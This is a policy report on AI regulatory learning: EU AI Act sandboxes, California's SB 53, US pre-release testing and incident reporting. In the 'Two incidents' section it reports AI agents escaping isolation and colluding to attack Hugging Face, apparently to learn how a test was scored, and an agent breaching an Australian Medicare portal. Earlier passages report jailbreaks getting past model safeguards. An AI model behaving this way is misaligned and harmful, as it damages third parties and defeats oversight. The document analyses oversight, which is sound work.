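The Act regulates AI systems according to risk, banning a few practices and placing its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone should get credit. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. A company that develops a high-risk system (a "provider") must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure. Before selling it, the provider must complete a "conformity assessment" to show that it has met these duties. For many systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

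The Act does not specify how accurate or robust a system must be. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) note in *MARLA* that experts have not agreed on thresholds for many of the required properties. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer reading the same article will think about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work.

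European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. If a system meets a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But the standards are late. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that the Commission had not yet adopted the sector-specific ones that companies need.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to regulate before its effects are known. Legislators who act that early need a way to correct the law afterwards.

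### The Act's provisions for learning

| Provision | What it allows or requires | What it could teach |
|---|---|---|
| National sandboxes (Articles 57 and 58) | Each member state must set up or join at least one | How the duties apply to particular systems |
| Testing in real-world conditions (Articles 60 and 61) | A provider may test a high-risk system outside a sandbox, under an approved plan | How the system performs with real users |
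| Codes of practice (Articles 50 and 56) | Companies and experts help write detailed guidance on some duties | Which ways of complying are practical |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Providers must track high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents | What goes wrong in ordinary use |
| Changes to the high-risk list (Article 7) | The Commission may add, alter or remove uses | Nothing by itself, but it lets the Commission act on evidence |
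| Periodic reviews (Article 112) | The Commission must re-examine the Act on a schedule | Whether the Act as a whole works |

Article 57 lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of the sandboxes. In a sandbox, a provider and a national authority agree on a plan for developing or testing a system for a limited time before it goes on sale. They may simulate real conditions or, where the sandbox allows it, test with real users. Small firms and start-ups get priority and do not pay for the core activities. At the end, the provider receives an exit report on the tests and what was learned. The authorities report on their sandboxes every year, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, collects their findings.

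Unlike Utah's agreements, these sandboxes give companies almost no relief from existing law. Data protection, consumer and equality rules still apply, apart from a narrow exception that lets some public-interest projects process personal data. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it is still liable for any harm its test causes to others.

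The Commission can update codes of practice fairly quickly because they are not legislation. In June 2026 it published one on labelling AI-generated content. Changing the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is harder. The Commission may add a use only in an area the list already names, such as employment or education, and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It may also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block either change. Adding a new area or a new ban requires amending the Act itself, which both must approve.

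Under the review schedule adopted in 2024, the Commission must reconsider the high-risk list and the list of banned practices once a year. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. As written, the Act is a form of planned adaptation because it combines scheduled reviews with organised ways of producing evidence. The reviews will be useful only if evidence from individual companies reaches the Commission.

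### One finding's route from a company to the Commission

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe this route with a model known as Coleman's bathtub, after the sociologist James Coleman, who used it to connect changes in society with the behaviour of individuals. The authors divide the actors in the AI Act into three levels:

- The micro level consists of the companies and public bodies that have to comply, and it produces the evidence.
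- The meso level consists of national authorities, standards bodies, the AI Office and the AI Board, where member states coordinate. These bodies explain the rules to companies and combine the evidence that comes back.
- The macro level is the Commission, which can revise the detailed rules and propose amendments to the Act.

One company's experience is usually too little evidence to change a European rule, so the model depends on the middle level to collect the experiences of many companies.

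*MARLA* adds a sequence of steps: map, assess, report, learn and adapt. It applies them to Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps organisations write the risk assessments that EU data protection law requires. Covenance took part in a pilot run by EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps member states prepare their sandboxes. EUSAiR's legal experts played the national authority, and researchers from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology ran the tests.

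In the mapping step, the participants concluded that the system was not high-risk and was subject only to transparency duties. Covenance asked for tests of accuracy and robustness anyway. The researchers compared the American language model that the agent used with a European one in English, Italian and French, and tried to trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers. Performance varied so much by language that testing in only one would have been misleading. The agent was also vulnerable to the tricks at first, and Covenance added safeguards.

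These results mainly helped Covenance, while EUSAiR learned how funding limited the sandbox itself. Each run of a language model costs money, and Covenance had to pay for all of the testing, so there were fewer tests and the results were less general. If every sandbox worked this way, regulators would learn most about the companies that could afford the most testing.

In the three-level model, Covenance produced this finding at the micro level, and EUSAiR recorded it at the meso level. EUSAiR would next send it to the AI Office, which could check whether other sandboxes had the same problem. The Commission could then change the rules for sandboxes, for example by requiring shared computing facilities or help with costs.

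The paper describes everything after EUSAiR's part as what "would" happen. One of its authors works at the AI Office, so at least one official there knows about the finding, but that does not replace a working channel. The pilot could not test the official channel because EUSAiR's experts were only standing in for a national authority.

*MARLA* also counts the June 2026 code on AI-generated content as an example of the cycle reaching the European level, because Covenance's duties had been unclear without it. But the Act had already provided for the code, and the paper does not show that the pilot influenced it.

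Companies may never share other useful findings. In a separate test, the researchers and the customer service staff of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg wrote more than a hundred challenges to look for bias in the bank's chatbot. They found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter rejected some requests that mentioned particular communities while accepting similar requests that mentioned others. The bank decided to fix the problem but did not have to report it, because the Act reserves formal reporting mainly for serious incidents and monitoring after sale. Other companies with similar chatbots could learn about it only because the researchers published their work.

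Even when sandboxes report their findings, the AI Office may struggle to combine them. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing tools use different measures and produce results in different formats. It presents open-source software that converts the results into a common format. One early pilot used the software to contribute to an official exit report, but did not test some of the software's main features, including its ability to run entirely on a provider's own computers, which hospitals and banks may need.

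Timing is also a problem. A company can change its tests within weeks, but national guidance may take months, and revising a standard or the Act takes years. By then, the company may have changed the system the evidence was about.

### How many states had a sandbox, and what Spain's produced

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reported in April that only Spain had a working sandbox. Five states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced their plans. Ahern collected these figures in June 2025, so they were almost a year old. They cover 26 of the 27 member states because her lists omit Greece.

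Other sources broadly agree. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) also counts Denmark's sandbox as operational, probably because the Danish data protection authority already ran a sandbox on AI and privacy law. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still found only one operational sandbox in May 2026.

Spain's sandbox opened for testing in April 2025. It received 44 applications and accepted 12 high-risk systems, selected to cover different fields. They included tools for assessing credit risk, transcribing emergency calls, checking job applications, recognising faces, giving early warning of incidents in crowds and monitoring patients by telephone. The data protection agency and the medicines agency also took part.

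The companies first received training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked whether the systems complied. Eleven of the 12 systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

The Spanish sandbox's main product was a set of technical guides to the high-risk duties, which Spain's AI supervision agency published in December 2025. Companies that never entered the sandbox can use these guides, whereas the FCA's advice in the UK's financial sandbox often stays with one firm. The ministry's announcement gives no figures for compliance costs or for faults found in testing. The sandbox could not show whether the high-risk duties make AI safer, because it had no comparison group and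 the duties did not yet apply. It did influence a bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026, which allows further sandboxes and requires the authorities responsible for the relevant sector and for fundamental rights to take part in each one.

Germany's energy and telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has run a smaller trial. Its *AI regulatory sandboxes* page describes a pilot, completed in March 2026, that followed two medical AI products and produced a document explaining what the Act's high-risk duties mean for medical devices.

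### The Digital Omnibus

With most sandboxes and standards missing, the EU postponed the deadlines through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and two other regulations to make them simpler to apply. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main deadline it postponed.

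| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Every member state has a sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, member states could have opened their sandboxes on the day the Annex III duties began, too late to help anyone prepare. The Omnibus requires them to open the sandboxes at least four months before the duties begin. But Spain's first group of companies took 14 months, so a sandbox that opens on the new deadline will probably not finish its first tests in time.

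The delay also leaves less evidence for the Commission's review of the whole Act. If the review still takes place in 2029, the Commission will have about 20 months of experience with the Annex III duties and 12 months with the Annex I duties, instead of the three years and two years it would have had under the original dates.

The Omnibus changed the rules in response to evidence that authorities and standards bodies were not ready. But officials could not have learned whether the high-risk duties were too strict or too weak, because no company had yet had to meet them.

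The Commission's proposal would also let the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, alongside the national ones. EUSAiR's plans for national sandboxes exclude general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office supervises directly.

### Rules for the sandboxes themselves

The AI Act leaves many practical questions about sandboxes to an implementing regulation, a more detailed law that the Commission adopts. The regulation should cover who can apply, how member states run and supervise the sandboxes, and how to ensure that taking part has the same legal effect everywhere in the EU. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until January 2026. The text was still a draft when Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues described it in October.

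Member states have therefore had to design their sandboxes, hire staff and draft national laws without knowing the final rules. Ahern warns that early sandboxes may have to change, which is partly why they are called pilots. The draft rules would encourage authorities to share the results of each project with companies that did not take part, as Spain did with its guides.

### Is some legal uncertainty useful?

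Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some uncertainty about what the law requires is necessary for learning. Suppose a small company makes software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires human oversight, but nobody has settled what that means for this product. The company proposes a method, the authority objects to part of it, and they try again until they agree on what is sufficient. If a standard had already settled the question, they would have had no reason for this discussion, and the regulator would not have learned from it.

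The paper also warns against settling details too early. A standard that suits today's systems may not fit later ones, so standards bodies would need to write more standards and the rules would become more fragmented. Large companies can afford to send more experts to standards committees, and may shape the standards for their own convenience. Companies might then meet the standards without thinking about whether their systems are fair or safe.

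Firms have a strong case against unclear rules. Surveys and studies cited by Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that such rules make companies hesitate to invest and leave them unevenly prepared. Surveys rely on firms' own accounts, and firms that want looser rules have reason to stress the costs, but the complaint is plausible because a small company cannot easily budget for a requirement that nobody has defined. Participants in a Belgian-led workshop on the Act's human oversight duty found its vague wording difficult but liked having room for different views.

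The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want legal certainty in the end and reject deliberately vague drafting. They support uncertainty only for a limited period and "within reasonable bounds", which they do not specify.

A lot depends on whether anyone records and shares the answers that companies and authorities work out. Spanish officials learned something from uncertainty because 12 projects had an authority to consult and the agency published guides afterwards. A company in a state without a sandbox faces the same uncertainty, but the regulator learns nothing from its difficulties. On present evidence, the EU has much more uncertainty than it can learn from. It would do better to set basic requirements now and leave open only the questions that sandboxes are studying.

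### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern identifies three difficulties that could keep the sandboxes from working even after every state has opened one.

National authorities need enough staff with expertise in the technology, product safety, data protection and fundamental rights, for systems as different as a credit-scoring tool and a crowd monitor. The Covenance pilot had no data protection specialists available during its tests, so the technical team had to write its own test cases and assume that its answers were correct.

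Experience with financial sandboxes may help less than expected. Seven of the nine member states that Ahern found preparing or planning an AI sandbox had already run a financial one. That share is only slightly higher than the figure of about 70 per cent she gives for all member states.

Coordination is difficult because authorities in 27 states will each interpret the same duties. One might accept a method of checking for bias that another rejects, and companies could then choose the most lenient sandbox. A sandbox's advice could also conflict with a standard published later. Czechia may reduce this risk by having its national standards agency set up the sandbox. Within each country, data protection and consumer authorities keep their own powers, so a company may satisfy the authority running the sandbox and still face action from another regulator. The Act allows states to run joint sandboxes,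 but Ahern found no sign that any planned to. EUSAiR ran no pilots involving several sectoral authorities, although it produced a plan for how they could share responsibilities.

Participation is voluntary, so companies also have to want to take part. The exit report has limited value for them. Authorities must take it into account and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent", but, unlike following a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption that the system complies. A company must also show its product to officials who may find serious faults and suspend the tests, and who may deal with its competitors as well. Larger firms may prefer to pay for private testing and legal advice.

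Some scholars favor giving companies that complete a sandbox a much faster conformity assessment. This would make sandboxes more attractive and avoid checking the same things twice. But a company could use its sandbox record to make an unsafe product look approved, and a sandbox with few staff might miss problems that an independent assessor would find.

Spain's sandbox drew nearly four applicants for every place, which suggests that demand exists. But this was one call in one country, before any other state had opened a sandbox. Companies may have hoped to help shape how the law would apply and to reassure investors, as acceptance into the UK's financial sandbox appears to have done. Regulators can learn only about the systems that enter, so their learning depends on enough companies continuing to apply.

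### A recommendation for fields without EU rules

The AI Act's sandboxes cover only AI. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on sandboxes more generally, alongside a European Innovation Act intended to help companies raise money and grow. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), the recommendation would create a common framework for areas not yet covered by EU legislation on sandboxes.

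Member states agreed on the text in December, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It calls on them to:

- set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a company brings its product to market afterwards;
- establish procedures for suspending or ending tests that fail or could cause harm;
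- make cross-border sandboxes easier, with agreements on how authorities share responsibility;
- keep paperwork low for companies and authorities.

Sandboxes under the recommendation can offer temporary exemptions from particular legal requirements, so a government could use one to test whether a requirement is still needed. The AI Act's sandboxes mostly cannot offer such exemptions.

The recommendation also gives guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages member states and the Commission to agree on how to evaluate sandboxes. This addresses a weakness of the FCA's scheme, which did not design its tests as experiments. Common methods could let officials combine results from small trials in several countries, if governments choose comparable measures before the trials begin.

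*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as both administrative coordination and a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, since national trials could show which rules are unnecessary. The trials could also show that a rule is needed, provided that governments publish those that went badly as well as those that went well.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government note published in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). This is easier to defend for a text that imposes no legal duties, but it leaves the EU without an official estimate of what the new sandboxes would cost or achieve. The recommendation only invites member states to apply it as soon as possible. Even when the AI Act's original, binding sandbox deadline was about a year away, most member states had announced no detailed plans.

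## Advanced AI models: testing and incident reports while rules are disputed

The EU's national sandboxes leave out general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A single model can write software, draft a contract and explain chemistry, so no one test covers all its uses. Developers also replace models within months. Governments, researchers and companies disagree about how much anyone needs to know about these models before a law restricts them.

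### How much evidence should come before rules

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought governments should first understand AI's "marginal" risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing computers. For example, a chatbot adds little risk by repeating instructions from a library book, but could add a lot by finding unknown flaws in banking software.

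The worry behind these statements is reasonable, because a rule based on a poor guess costs money, may miss the real danger and, like the casting factor, can outlast its justification by many years.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three statements and reply that demanding strong evidence first can make the evidence harder to get. What a government knows depends on who gathered the evidence and what was easy to measure. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably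 positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose, which is a reason to read the researchers' argument carefully but does not refute it.

Their main proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it strengthens the case for requiring reports, which supply evidence. The earlier example of releases and pilots assumed that a full release reveals whether a product is harmful. A reporting requirement makes that assumption more realistic without restricting access to the product.

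Companies may object that reporting is burdensome and that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers had already promised to take the most demanding measures on their list, and that a democracy should not need protection from facts about the products it uses. The first answer works only for large developers, so the duties need a threshold that exempts small ones. Reports also arrive after the event, so they are a poor defence against the sudden, extreme outcomes that Rowell and Wiener think adaptive regulation handles badly.

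The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, though he put more weight on the industry's growing power.

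### What both sides want

The two sides had moved closer by the middle of 2025. After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out that June. The report accepts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. Medicine can insist on randomised trials, but researchers do not yet have a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Because the evidence is so limited, the report recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that will produce information for later decisions. Later that year, the three scholars and both lead writers co-wrote with fifteen others *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a paper in *Science* arguing that policy should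 both draw on scientific evidence and help to produce it.

California then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

| Measure | Bommasani and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Publish them, to standards that policymakers set | Redacted version for the public, full version for authorities | Developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
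| Outside evaluators | Protect them from legal action | Require developers to use them | Developers disclose the evaluators' role but need not use any |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them | Protect and reward them | Protects them |
| Which developers are covered | A threshold that officials can revise or replace | A threshold of cost or computing power is good enough for process rules | A computing threshold, reassessed yearly |

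The remaining dispute is mostly about how much evidence should come before substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Support for reporting duties has since spread. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, asks policymakers for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". Casper and colleagues listed 15 evidence-generating measures and found that the EU had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025. The UK and the United States had each adopted the same one, setting up a government institute that studies AI.

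### California's incident reports and yearly reassessment

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must review their safety frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because developers often use a new model on their own systems before anyone outside can examine it.

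Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four types:

- tampering with a model that causes serious harm;
- a catastrophic risk that materialises;
- loss of control over a model that leads to injury or major property damage;
- a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. Members of the public can also send in reports. According to the section of the code published on the legal research site CounselStack, a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That is enough to alert an official, who would need much more information to find the cause.

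The public will not see the reports, because the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley exempts them from California's public records law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and public safety. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Outsiders can use federal crash reports on automated vehicles to look for patterns in one company's accidents, but they will not be able to do the same for an AI company with a yearly total for the whole industry.

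Three of the four types of incident under SB 53 require serious harm, so the reports may leave out the near misses that aviation investigators study. A model that broke into another company's computers and did little damage would probably count as an incident only if officials decided that it had evaded its developer's safeguards.

The provision for updating the law is closer to planned adaptation. Every year California's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and recommend changes to the legislature. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. A threshold of computing power can miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computation, and can catch ordinary models if computation gets cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers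 to allow for replacing the measure as well as changing the number. The department can only recommend changes, so a new definition still needs a vote, as did the proposals of Utah's AI office.

### Government tests before release

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong, while two government institutes also try to find dangerous abilities before a model goes on sale. The UK created its institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Developers give both institutes access to their models voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models to CAISI before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

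In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They compared the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development with those of earlier models. The American testers also tried publicly known "jailbreaks", or ways of getting around a model's safeguards, on Claude, and most of them worked. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had little time, but outsiders could still see which abilities they had tested and how the models compared.

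Later tests were much longer. Anthropic reported that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

A simple calculation supports that expectation. Suppose a skilled person needs 10,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with an equal chance in every hour. Testers who spend 3,000 hours in total would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding it (1 − *e*^−0.3). After release, 10,000 equally skilled people who each try for an hour a week would find it in about a week on average. Testers who find no jailbreak before release have therefore shown that the safeguards are not easy to break, but not that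 they will hold against everyone who will try. The developer also has to watch for successful attacks after release, as drug regulators watch for side effects.

### The American framework of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, then began to prepare an executive order. The consulting firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed version with a draft that the administration rejected in May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model and some in the industry wanted 14, but the signed order allows 30.

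The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a three-step scheme. Officials develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. These partners may receive the model well before it goes on sale to the public. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the administration had laid the basis for a workable system but should have made it compulsory.

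Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted under a different law. It sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of why access was suspended. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that the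 demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Only the first account describes a serious danger. Outsiders had no agreed standard for judging between the two because, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out, the decision rested on no formal testing process or threshold.

Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

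The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A few days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that it was unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for general release on 8 July. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called a "vibes-based system".

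*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its author, Adam Conner, objects mainly to the lack of rules and of any way to appeal.

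### A framework that nobody outside may read

The administration completed its voluntary framework at the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Joe Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what law authorised the scheme. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

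On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Its refusal letter lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged discussions among officials. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

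Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what the public still does not know, including which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters to the UK because its institute has tested American models before release.

Some of this secrecy is justified. If officials published their hacking tests, developers could train a model to pass them, and attackers could study them for ideas. But not everyone who could use the results needs to see the tests.

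| Who could use the results | What they would need | What the American scheme offers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of the model | What the model did, and which threshold it crossed | Officials may share assessments "as appropriate" |
| Other developers | The threshold, in terms they can design for | Unknown, since the list of companies with access is secret |
| Researchers | Enough to check whether test results predict real harm | Nothing public |
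| Congress and voters | How many models officials held back, for how long and why | Nothing regular; the public learned of the 2026 cases from the companies |

The row on researchers matters most for regulatory learning. Like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a test is useful only if models that do badly on it cause more harm in use. Officials could check this in secret by writing down what they expect of each model before release and comparing it with what happens afterwards. Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had done so, and so could not distinguish an agency that improves its tests after every model from one that guesses each time.

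Mistakenly holding back a harmless model is as hard to detect as mistakenly blocking a useful drug, and secrecy makes it harder. Fable 5 is an exception because it went back on sale. The government could now compare the danger it feared in June with the model's record since July, and publish the comparison without revealing any test questions.

The government could just as safely publish the number of models it has assessed, the general grounds for each restriction and the law it relied on, and let reviewers with security clearance examine the tests. Conner wants Congress to go further by requiring disclosure of any restriction on a model, providing access to the courts and possibly giving itself the power to overrule the president.

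### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

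The incident showed what hundreds of agents may do together, which a test of one agent at a time could not. Like crash reports without mileage data, it does not show how often such things happen.

How much the investigators could learn depended on OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could examine and could remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that, in drafting and editing, they kept in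 mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in.

A regulator can remove that pressure by making access compulsory. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the planned remedies would work. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports from companies insufficient and wants mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

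The second incident was less dramatic, but it shows more clearly what a reporting duty is for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, so for about three months officials could not warn anyone, look for similar breaches or consider whether their rules were adequate. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

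California's 15-day deadline might not have helped them. The breach caused little direct harm, so it may not count as a critical safety incident, and foreign governments are not among those with whom California may share reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also provides for incident reports, but those go to European authorities. Countries that use AI systems built elsewhere will need their own reporting duty or an agreement with the country that receives the reports.

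## Why regulators rarely assess innovation and safety together

In most of the cases so far, authorities measured either a technology's benefits or its harms. NHTSA collects reports of robotaxi crashes, but not of trips that blind passengers could not otherwise have made alone. Studies of the FCA's sandbox measured how much money firms raised, but not whether their customers were better off. A regulator needs both kinds of evidence to tell whether a rule is too strict or too lax. The main obstacles to collecting both are laws, budgets and the way governments divide work among agencies.

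### One rule at a time, reviewed by the agency that wrote it

Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, examined what each of the presidential orders and main statutes on reviewing American rules asked agencies to find out. They distinguish three goals. For the casting factor, "rule relevance" would mean asking whether castings still vary enough to need extra metal, and "rule improvement" would mean asking whether a lower factor would be enough for well-controlled foundries. "Regulatory learning", a narrower term here than in the European Commission's usage, means comparing many rules from several agencies. Such comparisons might show whether blanket safety margins work better than controls on the manufacturing process, or how long such margins usually outlast their justification.

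None of the presidential orders required the third goal. The federal government almost always asked the agency that had issued a rule to review it in isolation, and the reviews focused on relevance and cost. Reviewing one rule at a time can make that rule cheaper, but it cannot show which kind of rule leaves the most room for new products at a given level of safety.

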